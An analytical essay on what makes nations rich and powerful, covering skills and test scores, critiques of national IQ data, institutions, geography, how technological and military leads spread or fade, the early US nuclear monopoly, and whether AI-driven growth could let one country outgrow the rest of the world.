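Cunning was not enough for Cortés and Pizarro to hold on to the power they had won. The Spanish Crown could appoint governors, grant land and titles, and replace officials who died or disobeyed, and no conquistador could match that for long. The East India Company had its own armies and tax revenue and kept its position for a century, but Parliament could regulate it and finally took control of India from it. The Tlaxcalans, who had supplied far more soldiers than Spain, received lasting privileges from the Crown but remained its subjects.

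Spanish control was also less complete than these dates suggest. Dyck's review of recent histories describes the conquest as still unfinished at the end of the sixteenth century, and the Spaniards at first governed largely through local elites.

Spain's original military advantage ended long before its rule did. Within a few years of Cajamarca, Inca fighters had captured horses and were forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor for the Spaniards to seize, learned to fight on horseback within a generation. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and over the next few years drove the Spaniards out of seven towns. Most of their land stayed independent until the 1880s, long after Spain had lost Mexico and Peru.

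## Whether skills and invention make nations richer and stronger

Cortés depended on ships, steel and gunpowder that he could not have made himself. If a country's wealth and weapons come from what its people know how to do, more skilled nations should grow richer than others and find it easier to defeat them. Patel borrows a strong form of this claim from Garett Jones, who argues that IQ matters far more for nations than for individuals and, in *Hive Mind*, calls this the paradox of IQ.

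Skilled people may raise the output of everyone around them, so that most of the benefit does not appear in their own pay. Alternatively, high test scores may result mostly from wealth and good government.

### How one person's skill might benefit others

Jones favours spillovers to other people, and Marginal Revolution's *Garett Jones on The Hive Mind* (2011) lists the four routes he proposes, one of which is saving. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be more patient, and their savings pay for machines that make other workers more productive too. The link with patience is fairly weak. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray pooled the research and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait for a larger reward. Savings also cross borders, so patient people in one country may pay for factories in another.

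Intelligence may also make nations richer by helping people cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Jones pooled 36 experiments with this game at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Universities differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran a better experiment. They sorted volunteers into groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play repeatedly. When the game was likely to continue for many rounds, the groups began at similar rates of cooperation, but the high scorers then cooperated more and more while the low scorers did not. Outside the laboratory, laws and reputations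 also discourage cheating, so the difference may be smaller.

Jones's third route is teamwork in complex production, where one mistake can ruin everyone's work. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones added simple jobs to the model, in which a mistake spoils only one person's work. In this invented example, ten workers each do one step in making a product. The product is worth 1,000 if every step is right and nothing otherwise, and the workers share the proceeds equally.

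| | Careful country | Careless country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker gets a step right | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten steps are right | 90% | 35% |
| Average pay per worker | 90 | 35 |

A small difference in reliability makes the careful country 2.6 times as productive. If a worker from the careless country moves to the careful one, no factory team will want him, because he would cut its chance of success from 90 to 82 per cent. But he can clean offices, where he gets 91 per cent as much done as a careful cleaner. Employers have to pay a careful cleaner 90, or she would leave for a factory, so he earns 82. Within the careful country, skill changes pay by only about 10 per cent, even though it accounts for the whole gap between the two countries.

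The example shows that spillovers could produce the paradox, but not that they did, because real countries also differ in their courts, roads and ports.

The last route is policy. Jones argues that people with higher scores are more likely to support market-oriented policies, which benefit everyone. If so, part of the benefit that economists attribute to good government is due to skills. This route works only where governments respond to what people think, and many don't.

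### Test scores and economic growth

In 1960, Latin America was richer than East Asia and its people had spent more years in school. Over the next forty years East Asia grew far faster. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) argue in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* that years in school were the wrong measure, because students learn much more in a year in some countries than in others.

They put the results of international mathematics and science tests from 1964 to 2003 on a common scale and compared them with growth in income per person in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Their basic model is

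growth = γ · skills + β · other factors

where the other factors include income in 1960, since poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones. With years of schooling as the measure of skills, the model explained a quarter of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised this to three-quarters, and years of schooling then made no clear difference.

The estimate of γ was about 2, meaning that a country whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster each year. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average Mexican student and the average student in other rich and middle-income countries. Over forty years, income slightly more than doubles at 2 per cent annual growth, but grows almost fivefold at 4 per cent.

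| Comparison | Extra growth per year for one standard deviation in scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 50 countries | 2.0 |
| Only countries within the same world region | 1.7 |
| Without ten East Asian countries | 1.3 |
| Allowing for open trade and secure property rights | about 1.25 |

East Asia accounts for about a third of the effect, so the result is weaker without that region but still holds. Hanushek and Woessmann treat the last figure as a minimum, because skilled people may have produced the good institutions. It is equally possible that good institutions produced the skills, since a competent government may build good schools.

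To check that growth had not raised the scores, Hanushek and Woessmann used only tests from before 1985 and growth after 1980, which left 25 countries. The effect was at least as large. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but a country already growing fast in the 1970s could have had rising scores then and kept growing afterward.

Hanushek and Woessmann also looked at features of school systems that seem to raise scores, such as school-leaving exams set by an outside body, and used only the part of each country's score that these features predicted. The results were similar. But a government that runs honest exams may also run honest courts, which could also make the country richer, and they acknowledge that their method can't fully rule this out.

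Their comparison of immigrants to the United States deals with the problem better, because all of these workers live under American laws. Among 258,977 immigrants who went to school in their home country, earnings were about 16 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in that country's average score. Among 50,597 who came as small children and went to American schools, the home country's score made almost no difference. What students learn at school therefore seems to affect their productivity, and family background or national culture can't easily explain the contrast. But earnings measure only what workers gain for themselves, so the comparison doesn't test Jones's spillovers.

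Hanushek and Woessmann compared changes over time in 15 rich countries. Growth tended to speed up where test scores had risen, as in Finland, and to slow where they had fallen, as in Italy. Changes in scores explained 38 per cent of the variation in changes in growth. Fixed features of a country, such as its climate, can't explain this result, but 15 countries is a very small sample.

The most damaging criticism is that test scores predict later growth poorly. They should predict it better than growth at the time, because students take years to become a large part of the workforce. In *The Cost of Ignorance Revisited*, Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) used the same countries and test scores and found that scores explained 57 per cent of the variation in growth from 1960 to 2000, but only about 10 per cent from 1995 to 2014. They conclude that the original link was probably a coincidence.

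That goes too far, because crises and luck affect growth more over 19 years than over 40. But the shorter period can't explain most of the drop. If scores had the same effect in both periods, the variation from all other causes would have to be about twelve times as large in the later one. Halving the length of a period only doubles that variation, if good and bad years come independently. So either skills mattered less after 1995 or the original estimate was too high. Komatsu also found little evidence that test scores explain the rapid growth of South Korea and Singapore, the usual examples given for the theory.

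### The "national IQ" figures

Many researchers have relied on a much worse source. In 2002 the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published average IQs for 185 countries. They had test results for only 81, and made up the other 104 values by averaging the figures for countries they considered similar, usually neighbours. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar climates and incomes, so these invented values can make a correlation seem far better supported than it is.

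Many of the figures based on real tests are hardly better. In *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research*, the demographer Rebecca Sear (2023) points out that Eritrea's figure comes entirely from children in orphanages and Angola's from 19 people. If the average of 70 for sub-Saharan Africa were correct, a large share of the population would have trouble leading an ordinary life without help. Sear also argues that no test is fair across cultures, because every test disadvantages people with little schooling.

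Lynn never explained how he chose his samples. When the methodologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues searched the literature systematically in 2010, they found an African average of about 82. The choice of samples alone had shifted the result by 12 points, nearly a standard deviation. The higher figure doesn't measure Africans' underlying ability either, since the problem of unfamiliar tests remains. Wicherts told Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that a later version of the database, by Lynn's colleague David Becker, had many of the same flaws, and advised against using it until someone had validated it rigorously.

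Journals have been slow to act. In 2020, *Psychological Science* retracted an article that used the figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024), the Royal Society retracted a 2010 article on intelligence and infectious disease because problems with the study cast doubt on its conclusions. *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted another article in November 2025. Sear lists 174 studies that use the data and has written to 18 journals, but her complaints have led to only the last two retractions.

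The defects in Lynn and Vanhanen's figures matter for Jones's argument because he and Joel Schneider used those figures to estimate that the effect of skill on people's own pay explains about a sixth of income inequality between countries. That leaves much more for spillovers to explain, but the estimate is only as reliable as the data. Hanushek and Woessmann's work doesn't share this weakness, since they used standardised school tests and tried to correct for differences between the tests.

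Even perfect data could not show that some peoples are innately more intelligent than others, because scores depend on schooling, health and wealth. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of education raises a person's IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. Average scores in many countries rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genes to be the cause. Warne (2022), who takes a more favourable view of the national data, agrees that scores can't measure inborn potential and that the data can't explain why countries differ. Jones himself argues that better nutrition and schooling can raise IQ. If skills do make nations rich, the shared knowledge people learn from others may matter as much as individual intelligence.

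### Readers of the Encyclopédie

National averages may not reflect the few people who do most to bring in new technology. Nearly all Scandinavians could read by 1800, yet their countries fell behind less literate Britain. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, looked for such people among subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the French collection of scientific and technical knowledge. A cheaper edition came out between 1777 and 1779, though it still cost about six months of a carpenter's wages. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of sales, which shows where 7,081 French subscriptions went.

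France began to industrialise around 1750. Over the next hundred years, a typical city with subscribers to the Encyclopédie grew by about 67 per cent, and one without by about 30 per cent. When Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared nearby cities of similar size, those with subscribers still grew faster. Among cities with subscribers, those with more per person grew faster. Between 1700 and 1750 there had been hardly any difference in growth between cities with and without subscribers, as we would expect if scientific knowledge helped cities grow mainly once there were new machines to adopt.

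Regions with higher ordinary literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their marriage certificate, had taller soldiers, which suggests that people there were better off. But those regions did not grow faster.

Subscribers were often rich, but wealth alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that neither the number of noble families nor sales of other books predicted growth by itself. Growth probably didn't create the demand for the *Encyclopédie* either, because cities that already had a scientific society before 1750 also grew faster. A survey of about 14,000 firms from the 1840s suggests how knowledge helped. Firms in industries with many new inventions were more productive in places with more subscribers, but firms in older industries were not.

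Nobody tested the subscribers' intelligence, which is different from an interest in science. Cities also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, so part of their gain may have been other cities' loss. Still, this is good evidence that a small, well-informed group can benefit a whole city, as Trevithick's engine benefited Britain.

### Institutions and the reversal of fortune

Many economists think a society's rules matter more than its people's skills. These rules, which they call institutions, include whether owners can keep their property and who may hold office. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the most influential case for this view in "Reversal of Fortune" (2002), a study of former European colonies. Nobody recorded national incomes in 1500, so they estimated prosperity from population density and the share of people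 living in towns, because only productive farming could support many people.

"Reversal of Fortune" (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) found that the colonies that were richer in 1500 are poorer today. In 1500, Mexico, Peru and India were far more developed than the lands that became the United States, Canada and Australia. The paper estimates that if the share of people living in towns in 1500 was ten percentage points higher in one colony than in another, its income per person is now about half as high.

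Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by what Europeans found when they arrived. In crowded, prosperous places, they could take over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, as the Spaniards did in Mexico and Peru. Thinly populated places had little to take over, so Europeans settled there in large numbers and demanded secure property and a say in government for themselves. The difference mattered most when industry arrived, because many people then needed the freedom and security to invest. Most of the reversal happened in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which supports this explanation.

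In an earlier article, the three economists used the death rates of early settlers to try to show that institutions cause wealth. Europeans rarely settled where malaria and yellow fever killed them quickly, and they tended to set up harsher regimes there. If those deaths affect incomes today only through the institutions that followed, economists can use the link between deaths and incomes to estimate how much institutions affect incomes.

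Edward Glaeser and colleagues answered in 2004 that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so settler death rates would predict both skills and institutions. They also argued that nearly all poor countries were dictatorships in 1960, and that those with better-educated populations grew faster and improved their institutions afterwards. *Knowledge Elites and Modernization*, a later study by Squicciarini and Voigtländer, gives this some support, finding that French regions with more *Encyclopédie* subscribers made stronger demands for mass education and democracy in 1789.

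David Albouy criticised the data on deaths. For 36 of its 64 countries, the study used death rates from other countries, and some of the figures came from soldiers on campaign, who died at higher rates than soldiers in barracks. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that their result holds after reasonable corrections.

Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman studied the reversal by tracing where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. They confirmed it for territories, but found that the descendants of people from more developed societies still tend to be better off. Those descendants may have inherited knowledge, laws, habits, or land seized by their ancestors, and the study can't separate the effects of these inheritances. The finding still weakens the argument that institutions alone reversed the colonies' fortunes.

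### Geography

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond tries to explain, without assuming any difference in intelligence, why some societies conquered others. He even suspects that the New Guineans he worked with are more intelligent on average than Europeans. He points to the good wild crops of the Middle East and emphasises animals too. People tamed only 14 of the 148 kinds of large plant-eating mammal that they might have tamed, and 13 of those 14 came from Eurasia. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread a long way without meeting a very different climate or length of day. In the Americas, maize took thousands of years to adapt as it moved north from Mexico.

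Early farming fed rulers, metalworkers and scribes who grew no food. Living close to herds also exposed people to new diseases, and their descendants developed some resistance. Diamond's theory therefore accounts for much of what the Spaniards brought to Mexico and Peru.

Diamond's argument is less convincing about differences within Eurasia. Farming began in the Middle East, which is now poorer than northwestern Europe. Diamond suggests that mountains and broken coastlines kept Europe divided among rival rulers, so Columbus could try several courts until one paid for his voyage. In China, a single government could end ocean exploration, as it did in the 1430s. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two regions that also differed in many other ways.

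Acemoglu and colleagues argue that fixed geography can't explain a reversal. This is a problem for the simple view that hot countries are always poor. It is less of a problem for Diamond, because he is mainly concerned with the world up to about 1500, and because the lack of native wheat and cattle stopped holding Australia back once settlers had brought both.

### Where the explanations disagree

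All three explanations fit the fact that rich countries tend to have skilled people, secure property and mild climates. Researchers can distinguish between the explanations only by studying places that have some of these features but not others.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Where laws stay the same but scores rise, growth should speed up | True of 15 rich countries, but scores predicted growth after 1995 poorly |
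| Institutions | One people under two sets of rules should grow apart | North and South Korea |
| Geography | The regions with the best crops and animals should lead, whoever governs them | Eurasia's lead in 1500, but not the later reversal |

Korea is the clearest case of institutions making a nation richer. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided a country with one language, and the north had most of the heavy industry. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the South is now about 30 times the level in the North. Neither geography nor the skills people had in 1945 can explain that gap. But the South was a dictatorship for most of the time until 1987, so its success is stronger evidence for private property and trade than for democracy. The South also greatly expanded its schools, and institutions may have worked partly by building skills.

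Melissa Dell found a less extreme case in Peru. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced communities inside a fixed boundary to send a seventh of their men to work in the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of the boundary, where the land and the people were similar. Households just inside it still consume about 25 per cent less than those just outside, a gap that is hard to explain by innate ability or climate.

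Hanushek and Woessmann could not use the former communist countries to test the skills explanation because they lacked comparable growth figures for them. Around 1970, Hungary's 14-year-olds scored near the top in an international science test, but Hungary was much poorer than neighbouring Austria, so high skills apparently did not make a country rich if its rules were bad.

A direct test of Jones's spillovers would need something that raised skills in some regions of a country and not others, such as a programme against childhood malnutrition. If he is right, total output in those regions should later rise by much more than the extra pay of the people it helped. Workers in those regions whom it did not help should also earn more.

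### From wealth to strength

Wealth pays for armies, but a country's total output is a poor guide to its strength. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, but Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Britain's output per person was nearly three times China's, and it had steamships and better guns.

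Output per person matters for military power because a country can spend on its navy only what is left after its people's basic needs are met. Suppose two countries each produce 100 million units a year, and each person needs 400 units a year to live. The country with 100,000 people has 60 million units left for other purposes, while the country with 200,000 has only 20 million. Skills that raise output per person can therefore increase a country's military potential by a larger percentage than they increase its income.

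A small population still limits how much power a country can gain from skill. Singapore's students regularly score at or near the top of international tests, and its people are among the richest in the world. But it has only about six million people, too few to dominate Indonesia, which has more than forty times as many.

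## How long nations' technological leads last

Singapore is too small to dominate its neighbours, but a large country whose economy kept growing faster than everyone else's would eventually produce most of the world's output. How soon this happened would depend on how much faster it grew and how quickly other countries learned what it knew.

### A simple model of a lead

Suppose a leading country produces a share s₀ of the world's output, and its output grows faster than the rest of the world's by d a year. The ratio of its output to everyone else's is s/(1 − s), and the logarithm of this ratio rises by d each year. The time needed to reach a share s₁ is therefore

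t = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / d

The figures below are only illustrative. They show how long a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, would take to reach 90 per cent.

| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years to go from 25% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 165 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 20 | 16 |

This version assumes that other countries learn nothing from the leader. To add diffusion, let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's output per person divided by the followers'. The two are equal when x is 0, and the leader produces about twice as much when x is 0.7. New discoveries add d to x each year, and copying removes a fraction c of whatever gap exists:

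change in x per year = d − c·x

The gap stops growing when x = d/c, so the leader ends up e^(d/c) times as productive. With d at 2 per cent, the leader ends up about 1.5 times as productive if followers close 5 per cent of the gap each year, and 7.4 times if they close 1 per cent. A country that would have a quarter of world output without any technological lead would settle at about 33 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. It could reach 90 per cent only if followers closed no more than about 0.6 per cent of the gap each year. If the leader stopped making discoveries, x would halve in 14 years if followers closed 5 per cent of the gap each year, and in 69 years if they closed 1 per cent.

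The argument therefore turns on how fast knowledge spreads, which depends on the technology and on who is trying to copy it.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first, in the second half of the eighteenth century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 20 per cent in 1860. This means British manufacturing outgrew the rest of the world's by about 2.3 per cent a year. Britain's share peaked at about 23 per cent around 1880, and at the earlier rate it would have taken almost 150 more years to reach 90 per cent. Instead, it fell to 14 per cent by 1913, when the United States had 32 per cent and Germany about 15.

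The British Parliament tried to prevent copying by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting the export of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left secretly for the United States. Within a few years he was running a successful mill in Rhode Island.

Europe as a whole kept its lead for longer than Britain did. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Europe and India each made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790, and China made about a third. By 1900 Europe made 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2. Some countries fell even further behind. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* notes that Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. The model gives a lasting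 gap of that size if d is 2 per cent and c is only 0.6 per cent, though French rule until 1960 and the lack of a coast may also have contributed to Mali's gap.

A country's power depends more on its fastest-learning rival than on its slowest. The United States and Germany overtook Britain in industry while Britain's lead over Mali was still growing.

### Adoption rather than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in most industries, through their whole economy. Many other theories of national power assume that a country gets ahead by being first in an important new industry, such as cotton, steel or semiconductors. As the IMF's *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (2024) summarises his case, the spinning jenny and the water frame made British cotton production surge, but textiles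 accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income, and the spread of machinery and factories across many industries accounted for more.

On this view, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Drezner (2025), discussing Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reports that British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Ding finds a similar pattern in later periods. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States, where machine tools spread through many industries, became the leading economy. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States.

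Ding's theory helps explain why some leads last for decades. A rival can buy a machine or hire an inventor within a year, but it needs much longer to train thousands of people and reorganise its factories. However, the evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and the countries differed in other ways. The American population more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, when it was about twice Britain's, so the United States would probably have become the larger economy even if its factories had been no better than Britain's.

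### Japan catches up

Japan shows how quickly a determined follower can learn. In 1868 reformers took power in the name of the Emperor Meiji. They sent senior ministers to study the United States and Europe for nearly two years, introduced compulsory schooling, and hired foreign engineers and teachers at high salaries until Japanese people could replace them. The government also had many technical books translated. The economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein found that Japanese industries grew faster if they had more Western technical knowledge to use.

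In 1905 Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, only 37 years after the Meiji reformers took power. British shipyards had built all four Japanese battleships in the battle. The sales earned the shipbuilders money but also helped Japan catch up.

Japanese incomes took much longer to catch up. Angus Maddison estimated that British income per person was 4.3 times Japan's in 1870 and still 3.5 times in 1913. The two became nearly equal only in the early 1970s. A government can concentrate its best people and much of its money on a navy, so a country can become a military rival long before it is as rich or as skilled as the leader.

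### Three thousand years of technology

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) looked for much longer-lasting leads. They recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500 within the borders of more than 100 present-day countries. For the first two dates they checked for 12 technologies, including writing, wheeled vehicles and iron weapons. For 1500 they checked for 24, including paper, steel and ocean-going ships. They gave each country a score from 0 to 1 by averaging its scores in farming, transport, industry, communications and war.

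Countries that scored high on technology in one period tended to score high in the next. The correlation was 0.62 between 1000 BC and AD 0, and 0.69 between AD 0 and 1500. If each period had influenced only the one after it, the correlation between 1000 BC and 1500 should have been about 0.62 × 0.69, or 0.43. The actual correlation was also 0.69. A lasting factor such as geography may have favoured the same places throughout. Errors in the scores for AD 0 could also explain the difference, because the data give a very large area, including much of Africa, the same score for that date.

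Technology in 1500 explains 18 per cent of the variation in countries' income per person in 2002. The most obvious exceptions are the United States, Canada and Australia, which are rich today although their territories had some of the lowest technology scores in 1500. When Comin and colleagues gave each country the scores of the places where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500, the figure rose to 50 per cent. This fits what Chanda, Cook and Putterman found about former colonies. Again, the effect of inherited knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of seizing land. The direct link between technology in 1000 BC and income today disappears once the analysis controls for features such as distance from the equator.

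Leadership among the most advanced civilisations changed hands even as the broad pattern persisted.

| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | 1500 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the lists changed and the recent score measures how heavily people use modern technology compared with Americans. Western Europe was last of the four in 1000 BC and first in 1500. *Another, Simpler Look* similarly finds, using economic complexity, income and city size over up to ten thousand years, that the ranking of regions stayed fairly stable for limited periods but no early advantage lasted indefinitely.

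Institutions or culture could have produced both old technology and present wealth, so Comin and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other. To show how old technology could have led to present wealth, they use a model in which a country with technology A gains new technology each generation in proportion to A^γ. If γ is below 1, less advanced countries grow faster in percentage terms and early leads eventually vanish. If γ is about 1, leads persist. If γ is above 1, leads widen and growth soon becomes absurdly fast, so Comin and colleagues reject such values as a full account of the past. Their results fit a γ of about 1, with enough chance and other influences to weaken the link between old technology and present wealth over very long periods.

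### How weapons spread

States have stronger reasons to copy weapons than to copy most other inventions, yet some military leads last for decades. The political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes this to how much money a state needs to adopt an innovation and how much it must change its armed forces. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the first country to use an innovation keeps an edge if others adopt it slowly, but loses most of that edge if they can adopt it quickly. The table gives his main examples, some from Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

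| Innovation | What made it easy or hard to copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, rifles and the telegraph in war | All of Europe had them, but armies had to reorganise | Prussia combined them first, and others followed |
| The dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906 | Very expensive, but navies could use it much as they had used earlier battleships | It made Britain's older ships obsolete too, which helped Germany catch up |
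| The aircraft carrier | Very expensive and hard to operate | The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and many states built submarines and missiles to sink carriers |
| Nuclear weapons | Very expensive at first, but armed forces needed little reorganisation | Costs fell and a few more states built them, while others relied on American protection |

The country best placed to benefit from a new technology often fails to do so. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had made their careers on battleships and at first valued aircraft mainly for spotting where shells landed. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and worked out that carriers could attack by themselves. The British admirals may have been just as intelligent as their rivals, but they had more to lose from the change.

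Rivals can get around an advantage they can't copy. A submarine that can sink an aircraft carrier costs much less than a carrier fleet, so a lead in carriers can last for decades even as it becomes less useful.

Horowitz expected commercial technologies, and software in particular, to spread faster than purely military hardware such as stealth aircraft. He saw large computing costs as a possible barrier to military AI. The software in today's most capable AI systems spreads easily, but the very expensive hardware it needs does not.

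### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had very few atomic bombs during its monopoly on them, from 1945 to 1949. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives the totals as 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bombs, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a practice attack ordered in late 1948 by Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, bombers typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

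American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that the United States needed about 400 atomic bombs. President Truman looked "grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few it had. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the Western allies could muster about ten to meet an attack in Europe. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun the continent within two to six months. They believed atomic bombing would not win the war on its own, and that the United States would then have to raise a large army and fight its way back.

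American leaders also had moral objections to starting a war. The historian Gian Gentile notes that some military leaders discussed a preventive attack, often cryptically, but that it went against a powerful ideal of never striking first. We can't tell how much these objections mattered, because the weak arsenal would have discouraged an attack anyway.

The monopoly still seems to have given the United States some influence. Stalin dropped his demand for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and did not press his claims on the Turkish Straits. In June 1948 he blockaded the western parts of Berlin, but he lifted the blockade after American and British aircraft kept the city supplied. Soviet leaders privately feared a nuclear attack, though there is little direct evidence that this fear decided what they did in Berlin. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to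 avoid a war, having just lost more than twenty million people in the last one.

Spying helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Manhattan Project, passed technical details to a Soviet courier. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says that this information, combined with other sources, helped the Soviet Union make rapid progress. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet programme between six months and two years. Soviet scientists later published the secret record to show that the intelligence had helped them avoid some dead ends but left them many problems to solve. In 1946 American intelligence analysts already thought a Soviet bomb possible between 1950 and 1953. Soviet scientists had also learned from Hiroshima that such a bomb would work.

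According to History Today, the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union was insignificant beside the decades of confrontation that followed. It mattered more to the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted about four years and would otherwise have lasted between four and a half and six. The American arsenal passed 400 bombs in 1951, so without Fuchs the United States might have had as many bombs as it thought it needed before it had a nuclear rival.

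The United States kept a large lead in nuclear warheads long after 1949, but the lead gave it much less of an advantage. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but President Kennedy still preferred a deal to an attack because a few surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities.

### Whether AI could break the pattern

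Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AI could produce a lead that no longer fades. Once AI systems and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, and growth itself speeds up. In the simplest version, a country that starts with output Y₀ has after t years

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade or copy each other, one twice the size of the other. When the smaller has grown by a third, the larger is three times its size. Before the smaller has quite doubled, the larger is more than fifty times its size. In Comin and colleagues' terms, γ is 2, a value the past rules out as a lasting rule. The formula also reaches infinity in a finite time, so it can describe at most a limited period of growth.

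Trade changes which country or group wins. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they act as one large economy, and a leader with only a quarter of world output falls behind. The leader needs more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share from 25 to about 70 per cent. This comparison is generous, because by Maddison's estimates Britain's share rose only about threefold between 1700 and 1870, from 2.9 to 9 per cent. The rise is eightfold only if measured from 1500. A threefold rise in the ratio would take the American share to about half.

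Physical bottlenecks make it harder for a leading country to do without trade. No country can produce advanced computer chips without parts and machines from others, so a leader that stopped trading would at first produce much less. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI might be to show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Forethought replies that a leader could cut its ties gradually, or accept a short-term loss in order to dominate later.

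Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It concludes that a country could probably do so, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell their systems abroad, and the government would have to stop them even though this would make the country poorer. Forethought thinks a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states would be most likely to make such an effort. It also suggests that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

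Sytsma's simulations for RAND support the idea that copying is crucial, but they can't show how likely lasting dominance is. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader was at least 100 times as rich after 20 years. About 96 per cent of those extreme cases involved self-reinforcing AI progress. One term in the model works like c with its sign reversed, so a positive value makes a technology gap widen by itself. Sytsma drew this term uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs assumed a gap that widens by itself. The negative values come from research on how quickly past knowledge lost its value, but the positive ones have no historical precedent.

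So far, imitation has been fast. Forethought notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. The best downloadable Chinese models are still only months behind the American leaders, despite American export controls on advanced chips, though unreleased American systems may be further ahead. A lead of a few months could also come to matter more. If automated research made progress four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the present pace.

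Spying might also become harder. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the website LessWrong, one commenter argues that leaks would drop sharply once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months. But a thief who did get in could take far more than Fuchs did. The Soviet Union still had to build factories and train people to use the designs Fuchs passed on, whereas someone who copied an AI system's files would have the researcher itself and would need only enough computers to run it.

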